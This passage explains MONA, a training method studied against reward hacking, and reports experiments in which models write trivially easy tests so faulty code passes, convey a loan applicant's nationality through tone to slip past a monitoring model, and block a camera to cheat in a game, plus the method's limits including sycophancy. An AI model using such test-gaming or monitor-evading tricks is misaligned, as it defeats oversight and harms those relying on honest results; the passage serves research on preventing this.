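The researchers compared this method, MONA, with ordinary training on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad programs passed them. With MONA, it got lower scores on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.

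In another task, closer to manipulation, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but warned that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had very little to spare. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

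The third task was a simple computer game, monitored by a camera, in which a program had to push one box into a hole. The program could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Using the original team's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network cheated 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA.

The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scored the rewritten application by the outcome. The model again learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone, this time to sway the fixed copy. Even though it got credit for only one step, it had learned from its reader's reactions how to influence that reader.

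MONA also can't prevent tricks that work immediately. The AI still benefits from making an overseer think its current step is good, so Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't eliminate sycophancy. Applied to a psychic, MONA would stop rewarding her for winning a client's trust in order to exploit it next week, but she would still gain from telling him what he wants to hear.

MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought were not yet dangerous enough to justify the loss in performance.

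Good approval may also be hard to supply. In the camera game, the overseer's opinion came from a calculation that already contained the right strategy. Heath replaced it with simple programs that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original. A program that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so longer training might have improved the result or brought the cheating back.
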